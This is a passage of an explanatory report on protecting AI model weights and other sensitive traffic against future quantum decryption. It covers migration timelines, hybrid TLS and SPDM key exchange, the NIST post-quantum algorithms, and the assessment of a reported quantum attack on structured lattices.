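| Current model weights | 1 year | 3 years | 2030 | 2032 |
| Training methods | 3 years | 3 years | 2032 | 2030 |
| User conversations | 20 years | 3 years | 2049 | 2013 |
| Weights or data for state use | 25 years | 3 years | 2054 | 2008 |

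A developer who finished switching in 2029 would have protected its weights and training methods in time if a CRQC arrived in 2033. If the CRQC arrived at the end of 2030, the weights would only just be safe, and two years of messages about training methods would be exposed.

Chatbot conversations fail the test on either date. People tell chatbots about illnesses, legal trouble and their employers' plans, and some of this could still harm them decades later. Every conversation sent without post-quantum protection is therefore at risk if somebody recorded it. US rules declassify most records by default after 25 years, so every state secret sent without that protection since 2008 is also at risk if recorded.

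Three years is optimistic for a whole industry to switch. NIST cryptographer Dustin Moody says past cryptographic transitions took 10 to 15 years, according to The Korea Times' *Why the race is on to protect encryption*. A developer can move faster because it controls both ends of many of its connections. But if it took ten years, it would still be sending weights under the old method until the end of 2036, and a CRQC built in 2033 could read four years' worth of them. For weights, finishing the switch on time therefore matters much more than what an attacker is recording today.

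#### Whether old weights still matter

The one-year figure for weights depends on how quickly a model loses its lead. Using an index that combines results from many benchmarks, Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Once an open model has caught up, a thief gains little capability by decrypting the closed model's weights.

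The delay is longer in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* argues that the gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show, although it warns that private tests may exaggerate the gap if hosting companies run the open models badly. Doubling the cyber figure gives 12 to 14 months, so one year is a fair estimate, but a cautious estimate would be longer.

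A model can still be dangerous after other models surpass it. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned the security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at about $1,000 per release. But anyone can download GLM-5.3, so an attacker doesn't need to wait for a quantum computer to decrypt the recorded weights of a closed model with similar ability.

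The better reasons to protect old weights concern what an attacker couldn't get from an open model. Language models memorise some of their training text, so the weights may reveal private data. An attacker could also study them to find prompts that defeat the safeguards on the developer's newer models. Even if open models have caught up on average, the old model may have a particular skill, perhaps in biology, that open developers have deliberately left out.

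If these reasons justified five years of secrecy, the sum for weights would rise from four years to eight. If a CRQC arrived in 2033, weights sent in 2029, the last year before the switch, would be at risk. Weights sent in 2026 would still be safe, because they would be seven years old before anyone could read them.

### The hybrid key exchange

The most common protection against harvesting is a hybrid exchange called X25519MLKEM768. It combines X25519, an exchange on a 256-bit elliptic curve, with ML-KEM, the US lattice-based standard. Kwiatkowski, Kampanakis and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3*, define it for TLS, the protocol that protects web connections. The exchange takes one message in each direction:

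1. The client, such as a browser or a program fetching weights, creates a temporary ML-KEM key pair and a temporary X25519 key pair. It sends both public keys, which take up 1,184 and 32 bytes, for a total of 1,216.
2. The server checks that the ML-KEM key is valid and draws 32 random bytes. From these and the client's ML-KEM key, it computes a 32-byte secret and a 1,088-byte ciphertext that only the client can open.
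3. The server also creates its own temporary X25519 key pair and combines its private key with the client's public key, which gives a second 32-byte secret.
4. The server sends back the ciphertext and its 32-byte X25519 public key, for a total of 1,120 bytes.
5. The client opens the ciphertext to obtain the first secret, and combines its X25519 private key with the server's public key to obtain the second.
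6. Both sides join the two secrets, with the ML-KEM part first, into a single 64-byte value. They put this through a hash-based function, together with a fingerprint of the messages exchanged so far, to produce the symmetric keys for the connection.

X25519 alone would take 64 bytes in total, compared with 2,336 for the hybrid. The difference is trivial next to a terabyte of weights.

An attacker who recorded all this and later used a CRQC to find the X25519 secret would know half of the 64 bytes but still face 2^256 possibilities for the other half. A partly correct input would not help, because changing even one bit produces unrelated keys. An attacker who could break only ML-KEM would have the same problem with the X25519 half. Stebila, Fluhrer and Gueron describe the goal in *Hybrid Key Exchange in TLS 1.3* as security even if someone defeats all but one of the algorithms.

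The two breaks don't have to happen at the same time, though. If a CRQC arrived in 2033 and someone broke ML-KEM in 2040, a recording made today would become readable in 2040. For now, Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's lattice results of November do not endanger encrypted data.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues also point out a weakness that both halves can share. The client learns the server's 32 random bytes when it opens the ciphertext. If the server's random-number generator is poor, a malicious client may be able to use these bytes to work out the generator's other output, including the server's X25519 private keys. The researchers also warn that the security argument relies on how TLS includes the exchanged messages in its calculation, so designers can't assume the method is secure in another protocol.

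The server usually still proves its identity with an RSA or elliptic-curve signature. An attacker with a CRQC could forge that signature during a live connection and impersonate the server. But forging it years later would not reveal the key of a recorded connection, so a developer can adopt the hybrid exchange first and replace certificates later.

### How much traffic uses it

In December 2026, the date of Cloudflare's latest figure, 73% of human traffic on its network used post-quantum encryption. The share was just over half in October 2025 and, according to heise's *Cloudflare aims for full quantum security by 2029*, more than 65% by April 2026. Most people's browsers switched to the hybrid in ordinary updates, without any effort on their part.

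Automated traffic is further behind human traffic in adopting post-quantum key exchange. TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) reports, from Cloudflare's data, that 57.3% of all requests used it in the third quarter of 2026, up from 32.0% a year earlier. Bots made 35.5% of all requests that quarter. If about 70% of human requests used a post-quantum exchange, only about a third of automated requests did.

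Weights usually move between servers, with no browser involved. Only 18% of origin servers, the customers' own machines behind Cloudflare's network, support post-quantum key exchange, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears*. Cloudflare Radar's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide* bases this measure on daily scans for X25519MLKEM768. Many of these servers probably belong to ordinary websites, so the figure is a poor guide to support among the large cloud companies that carry model weights.

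Google announced in 2022 that it had added a post-quantum key exchange to the protocol its internal services use to communicate. Amazon announced in April 2025 that three of its cloud services, including the one that manages encryption keys, accepted ML-KEM hybrids. But a transfer uses the hybrid only if the software at both ends offers it. Otherwise the connection falls back to elliptic curves, usually without warning, so a developer who wants to be sure has to log which key exchange each connection used.

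### Releasing the key to a confidential machine

When weights travel as an encrypted file, their secrecy also depends on how the developer wraps the AES key for the confidential virtual machine. If the virtual machine's public key is RSA or elliptic-curve, anyone who recorded the wrapped key and copied the file could eventually read the weights.

This step is relatively easy to fix without a new chip, because software in the virtual machine creates the key pair. An ML-KEM public key is too long for the 64 bytes that Intel's and AMD's attestation reports reserve for the user's data, but a hash of it fits. Alternatively, the developer could send the wrapped key over a hybrid TLS connection that ends inside the virtual machine.

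Intel's attestation reports use ECDSA signatures on a 256-bit curve, and AMD's use ECDSA on P-384. An attacker can't use a recorded signature to decrypt the AES key, so these signatures can stay in use until shortly before the arrival of a CRQC, which would let attackers forge whole reports.

Some systems release keys to a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that many servers contain. The sender encrypts each secret to the TPM's endorsement key, which normally lasts as long as the chip. An attacker who broke this key could read every secret they had recorded on its way to that TPM. Milburn (2026), in *New TPM 2.0 specification aims to enhance security against quantum threats*, reports that the latest version of the standard allows ML-KEM for the endorsement key. Not all TPMs already in servers will gain this option, because manufacturers have to implement the new version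 first.

### From the processor to the GPU

Weights that arrive over a hybrid connection must still cross from the central processor to the GPU. NVIDIA's published driver code, with copyright dates up to 2024, supports only the P-384 curve for setting up the SPDM session between them. The server's operator, whom confidential computing is supposed to keep out, can record that session. A fast quantum computer could then break the P-384 exchange in a little over an hour, while the atom-based design that needs 10 days for a 256-bit curve would take about a month.

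The industry body DMTF added post-quantum algorithms to SPDM in version 1.4 of DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025). According to DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features* (2025), an ML-KEM session would begin as follows, with the processor as the side that makes the request:

1. The processor creates a temporary ML-KEM key pair and sends the public key to the GPU.
2. The GPU draws 32 random bytes, computes a shared secret and a ciphertext, and derives the session keys from the secret.
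3. The GPU signs a record of the conversation and adds an authentication code made with a session key. It returns both with the ciphertext.
4. The processor checks the signature, opens the ciphertext, derives the same keys and checks the code.
5. The processor replies with its own authentication code. Once the GPU has checked it, the two sides can exchange data under the session keys.

SPDM 1.4 has no hybrid mode because the two sides can't select two key-exchange algorithms at once. A chip maker that follows the standard must therefore choose between elliptic curves, which a CRQC would break, and ML-KEM alone. ML-KEM is the better choice against harvesting, but if someone later found a flaw in it, nothing else would protect the recorded sessions. TLS already has a suitable hybrid, which Kwiatkowski and colleagues define for high-security uses. It pairs P-384 with a larger version of ML-KEM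 and takes 1,665 bytes in each direction. DMTF would need its own security analysis before adding something similar to SPDM.

SPDM has also supported symmetric key exchange since version 1.1, which avoids public-key cryptography but requires the virtual machine and the GPU to already share a secret. That could work for a developer who owns the servers. A customer who rents a different GPU each day would have to trust someone else to install the secret on each one.

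The key exchange uses temporary keys, so NVIDIA might be able to add ML-KEM to existing GPUs through new drivers and firmware. The signature in the third step is harder to replace because it depends on the key in the chip's fuses, but it does not affect the secrecy of recorded traffic. The encryption built into newer versions of PCI Express, which connects processors to GPUs, does not solve the problem because the devices normally receive its AES keys through an SPDM session.

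Other manufacturers have promised post-quantum protection more often than they have given dates for it. In August 2025, Intel's Ronak Singhal called post-quantum resilience "our goal for Intel platforms in the coming years", according to StorageNewsletter.

### Links between data centres

Developers also move weights between their own sites to back them up, serve users in another region or train one model in several places. Many companies encrypt these links with IPsec, which protects all traffic between two networks. Its usual key exchange relies on either elliptic curves or an older method, and Shor's algorithm breaks both. Cloudflare Radar's *Post-quantum encryption adoption from AS14466* links to an announcement that Cloudflare's IPsec service now supports hybrid ML-KEM and works with equipment from Cisco and Fortinet.

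A company that owns both sites can avoid the public-key exchange. MACsec, which encrypts traffic on a single network link, can run on a symmetric key that staff install at both ends. An attacker who recorded the traffic would then have to break AES to read it. Installing keys by hand is practical for a few dozen links between buildings, but hardly for every connection inside them.

An attacker needs only one weak link on the route. Mike Wilkes of the security company Aikido Security compared the migration to a relay race in which everyone has to carry the baton, The Korea Times reports. For weights on rented NVIDIA hardware, the links are in this state:

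| Step | Who could record it | Key establishment now | Post-quantum option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload over the internet | Anyone on the network path | Hybrid if both ends offer it, otherwise elliptic curves | X25519MLKEM768, already in wide use |
| Transfer between data centres | Anyone with access to the cable or network equipment | Often elliptic curves | Hybrid IPsec, or symmetric keys installed by hand |
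| Release of the weight key | Anyone on the network path, including the server's operator | Usually RSA or elliptic curves | ML-KEM in software, or hybrid TLS into the virtual machine |
| Processor to GPU | The server's operator | P-384 alone | ML-KEM through SPDM 1.4, if the manufacturer adds it |

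## The algorithms that replace RSA and elliptic curves

ML-KEM, the newer half of the hybrid key exchange, came from a public competition that NIST opened in 2016. NIST invited cryptographers worldwide to submit quantum-resistant methods for key establishment and signatures, and published the entries so others could attack them.

### How NIST chose

NIST accepted 69 submissions in 2017 and narrowed them to 26 in January 2019 and then to 15 in July 2020. Attacks run on ordinary computers later broke two candidates that had lasted well into the competition.

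Rainbow, one of three finalists for signatures, used systems of quadratic equations with a hidden layered structure. In February 2022 Ward Beullens of IBM Research showed how to recover a private key for its smallest version in a weekend on a laptop. Rainbow dated from 2005, so cryptographers had taken 17 years to find a practical attack. SIKE relied on maps between elliptic curves. It had just reached the fourth round when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven broke its smallest version in about an hour, using a theorem published in 1997. Cryptographers found both attacks during the competition, but only shortly before the schemes might have been standardized.

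In July 2022 NIST selected four algorithms, three of which use lattices. In August 2024 it published standards for all but FALCON under new names, according to FedScoop's *NIST releases three encryption standards to prepare for future quantum attacks*. Kyber became ML-KEM, Dilithium became ML-DSA, and SPHINCS+, which uses only hash functions, became SLH-DSA. FALCON will become FN-DSA. NIST had already approved two older hash-based methods, LMS and XMSS, in separate guidance.

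### ML-KEM: equations with small errors

Patton and Schwabe (2025), in *Prepping for post-quantum*, explain ML-KEM through a simplified version that encrypts a single bit. It works even with two secret numbers and arithmetic that keeps only the last two digits, so that 173 becomes 73 and −48 becomes 52:

1. The recipient chooses two small secret numbers, 2 and 1, and four random coefficients. These give two totals: 37 × 2 + 12 × 1 = 86, and 45 × 2 + 83 × 1 = 173, or 73.
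2. The recipient adds small random errors, here +1 and −1, and publishes the coefficients with the altered totals, 87 and 72. This is the public key.
3. The sender combines the two equations, using small random multipliers. If both multipliers are 1, the coefficients add up to 82 and 95 and the totals to 159, or 59.
4. The sender adds fresh errors of −1, +1 and +1 to get 81, 96 and 60. To encrypt a 1, the sender also adds 50 to the last number, which makes it 110, or 10. To encrypt a 0, the sender adds nothing.
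5. The recipient receives 81, 96 and 10, and uses the secret numbers to calculate 81 × 2 + 96 × 1 = 258, or 58. Subtracting 58 from 10 gives −48, or 52. This is close to 50, so the bit is 1. A result close to 0 or 100 would mean 0.

Without the errors, anyone could solve the two equations with school algebra and get 2 and 1. With an error of one in each total, an eavesdropper who treats 87 and 72 as exact gets 47 and 79 instead. The sender's errors protect the multipliers in the same way.

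With only two secret numbers, an attacker could try every small pair. ML-KEM-768, the version in the common web hybrid, works modulo 3,329 and has 768 secret numbers, each between −2 and 2, which gives about 10^537 combinations. Instead of trying them all, the best attacks use a lattice made up of the exact totals that the coefficients can produce. The published totals lie close to one of its points. Finding that point would reveal the secret, but nobody knows a practical way to do so in hundreds of dimensions.

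Cryptographers call this problem learning with errors. The formal assumption is that nobody can tell the noisy totals from random numbers much better than by guessing. Patton and Schwabe point out that the public key and the ciphertext both have this form, so an eavesdropper would learn nothing about the encrypted bit if the assumption holds.

A full table of coefficients for 768 secret numbers would have 589,824 entries. ML-KEM divides it into nine blocks in which each row is a shifted copy of the row above, with some signs reversed, so 2,304 numbers generated from a 32-byte seed determine the whole table. The public key therefore needs only the seed and 768 totals of 12 bits each, 1,184 bytes in all. The lattice is called "structured" because of this regularity, which may also help an attacker.

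The real algorithm encrypts 256 random bits at once, and both sides hash them to obtain the shared key. It also derives the sender's multipliers and errors from those bits. After decrypting, the recipient can therefore repeat the encryption and check that it produces the same ciphertext. Without this check, an attacker could send slightly altered ciphertexts and learn about the secret numbers from which ones decrypted wrongly.

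### ML-DSA: signing with rejection

An ML-DSA public key also consists of coefficients and noisy totals for a list of small secret numbers. To sign a message, the signer:

1. Chooses a "mask", a list of random numbers much larger than the secret ones.
2. Applies the public coefficients to the mask, rounds the results, and hashes them with the message. The hash determines a challenge, a list of mostly zeros with a few entries of 1 or −1.
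3. Multiplies the challenge by the secret and adds the mask. The result is the response.
4. Starts again with a new mask if any number in the response is too close to the edge of its range. Otherwise, the signature is the challenge and the response.

The verifier applies the public coefficients to the response and subtracts the challenge multiplied by the public totals. The secret cancels out, leaving the signer's results from the second step plus small errors, which rounding removes. The verifier then hashes the rounded results with the message, which should give the same challenge. A forger would have to find a suitably small response without knowing the secret.

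The fourth step stops signatures from leaking the secret. Suppose each number in the mask is between −10 and 10, and the secret part adds between −2 and 2. A response of 12 could only come from a mask of 10 and a secret part of 2, so publishing it would reveal both. If the signer publishes only responses from −8 to 8, each is equally likely whatever the secret part is.

In this example, the signer keeps 17 of 21 responses. In ML-DSA-87, the largest version, the masks range up to about half a million in each direction, but all 1,792 numbers in the response have to pass, and signing takes 3.85 attempts on average. Signing time therefore varies, while verification runs only once.

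### LMS and XMSS: chains and trees of hashes

A hash function is enough to build a signature that works once. To sign a number from 0 to 15, the signer picks a random secret, hashes it 15 times and publishes the final value as the public key. The signature for 9 is the value after nine hashes. Anyone can hash it six more times and check that the result matches the public key.

Anyone could also hash the signature for 9 once more to obtain a signature for 10. To prevent this, the signer uses a second chain to sign 15 minus the number, here 6. To change 9 to 10, a forger would need the second chain's value after five hashes, and nobody can run the hash backwards to get it from the value after six.

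The method fails if the signer reuses the chains. A signature for 4 reveals the values after four hashes on the first chain and 11 on the second. A forger who also has the earlier signature can start from the values after four hashes on the first chain and six on the second, then hash forward to sign 5, 6, 7 or 8.

A real message needs 67 chains. Its 256-bit hash splits into 64 digits from 0 to 15, each with its own chain, and three more digits serve the same purpose as the second chain. LMS can instead use digits from 0 to 255, which takes 34 chains. This makes the signature about half as long but each chain 17 times longer.

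A hash tree joins many one-time keys under one public key. With four one-time keys, A to D, the signer hashes each key's public part to make a "leaf". The signer then hashes A's leaf with B's and C's with D's, and hashes those two results together to get the root, which is the public key everyone trusts. A signature with C includes D's leaf and the combined hash of A and B. The verifier works out C's public part from the chains and uses these two hashes to recalculate the root. With 1,024 leaves, a signature needs only ten of these extra hashes.

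LMS and XMSS both work this way, so the signer must keep count of the leaves it has used and never use one twice. Only the signer has to keep this count. Restoring a signing server from an old backup could reset the count and make the server reuse a leaf, so NIST requires signers to keep the private key in a hardware module that does not export it.

The signer must also decide at the start how many signatures the key can make, because adding leaves would change the root. But Fluhrer and Dang note in an internet draft on smaller LMS signatures that these methods have small keys, are efficient to compute, and probably have excellent security.

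### SLH-DSA: no count to keep

SLH-DSA has so many leaves, 2^63 in its smallest version, that the signer can choose one at random. No computer could hash them all to find a single root, so this version uses seven layers of small trees with 512 leaves each. A one-time key in each layer signs the root of a tree in the layer below. The signer generates only the seven trees on the path to the chosen leaf. Regenerating a tree always gives the same root, so a one-time key never signs two different roots.

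Because the signer might still choose the same bottom leaf twice, each of these leaves holds a key that stays secure for a few uses. The key contains 14 sets of 4,096 secret values, and the hash of the message determines which value to reveal from each set. After two signatures from the same leaf, a forger would know at most two values in each set. The chance that another message needs only those values is about 1 in 2^154.

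This makes SLH-DSA signatures large and slow to produce. NIST puts the smallest at 7,856 bytes and says signing takes 2.2 million hash calls, or about 0.2 seconds on a 3.1 GHz Intel processor. Verification takes about 2,000 hash calls. Fluhrer and Dang (2024), in *Smaller Sphincs+*, trace the size to the original call for proposals, which required full security even after 2^64 signatures with one key. There are also "fast" versions, but their signatures are longer and slower to verify, according to IETF's *SLH-DSA for X.509* (2024).

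### Sizes and speeds

The ML-DSA sizes below come from Live Trading News' *How ML-DSA-87 Opens the Door to Government Contracts*, a promotional article that reproduces them from the standard. The FN-DSA sizes come from Project Eleven's *FN-DSA* and could change before NIST publishes a standard.

| Algorithm | Public key (bytes) | Signature or ciphertext (bytes) | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| X25519 | 32 | 32 | Baseline for key establishment |
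| ML-KEM-768 | 1,184 | 1,088 | Similar to X25519 |
| ML-KEM-1024 | 1,568 | 1,568 | Somewhat slower than ML-KEM-768 |
| ECDSA P-384 | 97 | 96 | Baseline for signatures |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 | 3,309 | Similar to ECDSA, but signing time varies |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | Somewhat slower than ML-DSA-65 |
| FN-DSA-1024 (no standard yet) | 1,793 | 1,280 | Fast to verify, slower to sign |
| LMS, 1,024 signatures, 34 chains | 56 | 1,452 | About 4,300 hashes to verify |
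| XMSS, 1,024 signatures, 67 chains | 68 | 2,500 | More chains than LMS, but much shorter ones |
| SLH-DSA, smallest version | 32 | 7,856 | About 2,000 hashes to verify, 2.2 million to sign |
| SLH-DSA, small version at the highest security level | 64 | 29,792 | Slower again |

Patton and Schwabe write that lattice methods often take no more processor time than elliptic curves, and sometimes less. Their main disadvantage is size. An ML-DSA-87 signature is 48 times as long as a P-384 one.

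### What NIST has not finished

NIST has been slow to standardise FN-DSA. Its signer hashes the message to a point in space and finds a nearby lattice point, which gives short signatures but requires delicate floating-point arithmetic. Different processors can round floating-point numbers differently, and careless code can leak the key. Perlner's *FIPS 206 Status Update* (2025) described the draft standard as "basically written, awaiting approval", but NIST's *Publications* (2017), a running list updated in August 2026, still included no draft. The earlier standards took a year to go from draft to final, so FN-DSA is unlikely to be final before the second half of 2027.

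HQC is a backup for ML-KEM that uses error-correcting codes instead of lattices. Its keys and ciphertexts are several times larger. NIST selected it in March 2025 and planned to publish a draft in about a year and a final standard in 2027. The August list had no HQC draft either, so the 2027 date also looks doubtful.

The smaller versions of SLH-DSA are further along. In April 2026, *Additional SLH-DSA Parameter Sets for Limited Signature Use Cases* (Moody and Dang, 2026) proposed six of them for signing software, firmware and certificates. They limit each key to 2^24 (about 16.8 million) signatures. A chip maker would be very unlikely to reach that limit by signing firmware releases, but a key that signed one attestation report per second would reach it in 194 days. The proposal was still a draft in August.

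NIST opened a separate competition for signatures in 2022, mainly to find alternatives to lattice-based schemes. The Quantum Insider's *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Signature Algorithms to Third Round* (2026) lists shorter signatures and faster verification as further aims. Nine candidates reached the third round in May 2026, and NIST expects that round to last about two years. HAWK was the only lattice scheme among them. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* records that its designers withdrew it after Anthropic's attack.

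Some of the eight remaining candidates are related to schemes that were broken earlier. Rainbow's designers started from UOV, a simpler scheme without the extra layers that Beullens exploited. Like SIKE, SQIsign uses maps between elliptic curves, but it doesn't publish the extra information that the attack on SIKE needed. If drafting takes as long as NIST planned for HQC, a standard from this competition would arrive around 2030, too late for chips now in design.

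### Choosing an algorithm for each use

LMS and XMSS suit boot firmware best. The chip only has to compute hashes to check a signature, and the maker signs a limited number of releases at a site where it can keep a reliable count of signatures. An LMS signature of 1,452 bytes is about four times as long as the H100's RSA signature, but the difference hardly matters compared with the size of the firmware. A maker that signs at several sites and doubts it can keep a reliable count should use SLH-DSA or ML-DSA.

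With LMS, a chip that signs attestation reports would have to track which one-time keys it has used, and an owner might cut the power or restore old memory to make it reuse one. SLH-DSA avoids this problem but would be slow on a small security processor, which leaves ML-DSA as the practical choice today. NVIDIA's five certificates and one report signature now contain about 1 kilobyte of keys and signatures. With ML-DSA-87 that would grow to about 41 kilobytes, which is still very little for a server. The secret stored in the chip's fuses could be shorter than today's, because a 32-byte seed can generate an ML-DSA private key, while a P-384 private key takes 48 bytes.

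ML-KEM suits sessions because both sides can create a fresh key for each connection with little overhead. A hybrid is preferable where the protocol allows one.

Archived weights can stay encrypted with AES. An owner who keeps the AES key in their own hardware module needs no public-key method. To send the key to someone else, they can wrap it with ML-KEM-1024, which adds about 1.6 kilobytes. For training logs and other records that people may check decades later, SLH-DSA is the cautious choice. Signing can take a fraction of a second, but that delay is acceptable for archives, and even a 30-kilobyte signature is negligible compared with the size of the record.

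## How far lattice cryptography can be trusted

ML-KEM and ML-DSA both depend on the unproven assumption that certain lattice problems are too hard even for quantum computers. Cryptographers believe it because theorems connect the security of random keys to the hardness of older lattice problems, and because attacks have improved only slowly over more than 40 years. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by its AI models, that weakens the assumption in theory for the structured lattices both standards use.

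### What the theorems guarantee

A problem can be hard in general but easy for some of the keys people generate. Some RSA keys are weak, for example, because the product of two primes that are very close together is easy to factor. In 2005 Oded Regev gave a reason to think this is less of a problem for learning with errors, the noisy-equation problem behind ML-KEM. He proved that anyone who could solve random cases of it could also use a quantum computer to find fairly short vectors (steps from one lattice point to another) in every lattice of a related size. If finding them is hard in even one such lattice, random keys are hard to break too.

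The theorem gives much less assurance about a particular key length, because the conversion from one problem to the other is too inefficient to yield a useful security estimate for ML-KEM's 512 to 1,024 secret numbers. Designers therefore choose key sizes based on the best known attacks. The matching theorems for structured lattices assume that the hardest of those lattices are hard to solve, so they would offer no assurance if all structured lattices turned out to be easy.

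FN-DSA, the signature scheme that NIST has yet to standardise, has less theoretical support. It uses an older lattice problem called NTRU. *Beyond LWE* (2026) describes a proof that a version of NTRU is as secure as a structured form of learning with errors, but that version uses much larger secret numbers than FN-DSA does.

### Four decades of attacks

Practical attacks operate on a lattice's basis, a set of vectors that can be added and subtracted to reach every point in the lattice. Quanta Magazine's *Celebrated Cryptography Algorithm Gets an Upgrade* (2023) uses [3, 2] and [1, 4] as an example basis. The vectors [3, 2] and [13, 12] are a worse basis for the same lattice because [13, 12] is needlessly long. Subtracting [3, 2] from [13, 12] four times gives [1, 4], and subtracting [1, 4] from [3, 2] gives [2, −2], the shortest vector in this lattice.

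An attacker can build a lattice from an ML-KEM public key in which one unusually short vector reveals the secret. The LLL algorithm, published in 1982, quickly shortens the vectors in a lattice's basis, but in hundreds of dimensions they remain far too long to reveal a key. BKZ, a stronger algorithm based on LLL, repeatedly finds the shortest vector in smaller blocks of the basis. Larger blocks produce shorter vectors, but the running time grows exponentially with block size.

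The fastest known way to search a large block is sieving, which collects a huge number of vectors and subtracts pairs that nearly coincide to get shorter ones. Sieving a block of β dimensions takes about 2^(0.292β) steps. Researchers lowered the constant from 0.415 in 2008 to 0.292 in 2016, and the best quantum versions lower it only to about 0.26. ML-KEM's designers estimated that breaking the smallest version, ML-KEM-512, would take blocks of about 400 dimensions and 2^118 steps, and that the two larger versions would take about 2^182 and 2^256 steps. For ML-KEM-512, the sieve would have to store around 10^25 vectors.

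Real attacks have only reached much smaller sizes. Researchers at XJTLU, a Chinese-British university in Suzhou, report finding shortest vectors in 200 and 210 dimensions (XJTLU 2026). In March they also announced breaking a reduced version of ML-KEM with 256 secret numbers, half as many as the smallest standard version. This attack took about four weeks on 16 consumer graphics cards, equivalent to 15 months on one. Sieving takes about 7.6 times as much work for every ten extra dimensions, so 400 dimensions would take roughly 5 × 10^16 times as much work as 210.

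Quantum attacks have a shorter history. In 2002 Regev showed that a quantum solution to the dihedral coset problem would also solve some lattice problems. Greg Kuperberg found a faster-than-exponential algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, but it does not work with the errors that Regev's conversion introduces. Between 2014 and 2017 several teams found efficient quantum algorithms for ideal lattices, the very regular kind that Bernstein would no longer use as a foundation. These algorithms find vectors that are too long to break ML-KEM, but they were an early sign that structure might help a quantum attacker.

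### The false alarm of April 2024

On 10 April 2024, Chen (2024) claimed a much stronger result in *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*: a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for learning with errors, meaning one whose running time would grow only as a fixed power of the problem's size. Combined with Regev's theorem, it would have approximated the length of the shortest vector in any n-dimensional lattice, structured or not, to within a factor of about n^4.5.

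The claim did not cover ML-KEM's parameters, because the algorithm needed much smaller errors relative to the modulus. It still alarmed cryptographers, since an attack on all lattices would have undermined the main reason for trusting any of them. Eight days later, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found an error in the ninth step. Chen could not repair it and withdrew the claim.

The episode is weak evidence that lattice cryptography is secure. It showed that experts could check a difficult quantum algorithm within days, but finding a mistake in one attack does not make other attacks less likely.

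### The quantum algorithm of November 2026

Some of the cryptographers who saw Anthropic's four papers before publication helped to write the main independent assessment, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). (CIRG is the Cryptography Incident Review Group.)

The new algorithm exploits the pattern of shifted rows in ML-KEM's table of coefficients, which comes from a structure called a power-of-two cyclotomic ring. The table is made up of square blocks. The width of each block is the degree, n, and the number of blocks along each side of the table is the rank, k.

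CIRG gives the running time as n^(poly(k) log n), where poly(k) is some polynomial in k, and leaves out smaller factors. If k stays fixed, this is quasi-polynomial: it grows slightly faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than an exponential. For example, if c stands for poly(k) and logarithms are to base 2, then log n is 8 when n is 256, and the running time is 2^(64c). Doubling n to 512 raises log n to 9 and the running time to 2^(81c). The exponent grows by about a quarter, whereas the exponent of the older attacks would roughly double.

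However, c is very large. Even on assumptions that favour the attacker, CIRG estimates that 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break ML-KEM-512 or ML-DSA-44, the smallest versions of the two standards. (NPR gave a similar figure as a number of qubits, but CIRG was counting operations.) If the smaller factors are ignored, c must be at least about 16. The table uses that value and assumes that the exponent of the older attack grows in proportion to n. Its operation counts are only illustrative, and the real ones for the new attack would be higher.

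| Degree n, with k fixed at 2 | Older attack | New quantum attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 (ML-KEM-512) | 2^118 | 2^1,024 |
| 4,096 | 2^1,888 | 2^2,304 |
| 8,192 | 2^3,776 | 2^2,704 |
| 65,536 | 2^30,208 | 2^4,096 |

The new attack becomes better than the old one only at some n between 4,096 and 8,192, where both are far from practical. At n = 256, it would be better only if c were below 2.

The higher security levels of ML-KEM and ML-DSA also make the new attack slower, because they keep n at 256 and raise the rank k, which for ML-KEM goes from 2 to 3 to 4. Scott Aaronson, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, points out that the attack's running time is exponential in a polynomial of the rank. The danger to these standards may therefore depend on whether someone can reduce the effect of k on the running time.

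The larger version of FN-DSA instead raises the degree from 512 to 1,024 and keeps the same rank. By the formula, that would raise the exponent of the new attack by only 23%, so an improved attack might weaken the larger version of FN-DSA more than the larger versions of ML-KEM. CIRG's resource estimate does not cover FN-DSA, but *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) includes it among the schemes whose security analysis the results could affect.

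#### How much confidence the papers should change

In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), Anthropic said it had tried and failed to extend the algorithm into a practical threat. It still considers ML-KEM and ML-DSA two of the strongest public-key algorithms, but it has less long-term confidence in structured lattices and calls the result "a limited signal" that someone may find weaknesses in them.

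CIRG says more directly that it is reasonable to expect improvements soon, but it leaves open whether they will make the actual standards easier to break. Vadim Lyubashevsky, who co-led the team behind two of NIST's chosen algorithms, told Shao (2026), in *Days after Anthropic’s cryptography breakthrough, NSA urges national security systems*, that the gap was too large for him to name any one breakthrough that would close it. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz of Cornell said the attack would need a computer much larger than the observable universe, but he still took it seriously because it uses ideas that specialists did not know about and have only begun to understand.

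Outsiders will also need time to check the result, because no machine can run the attack. Ryan expects that working out the implications for the standards will take weeks or months, and advises organisations already using them to change nothing for now, because rushing to change keys or algorithms is more likely to expose data.

Anthropic found no faster quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no faster attack on ordinary computers against mainstream lattice systems, structured or unstructured. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, the papers also show how solving one lattice problem helps solve another, and refine estimates of how well existing techniques work. CIRG says some of these findings strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices. A failed search for attacks is harder to interpret, because its value as evidence depends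 on how thoroughly the models searched. CIRG has asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems withstood the attacks and how much effort they spent on each.

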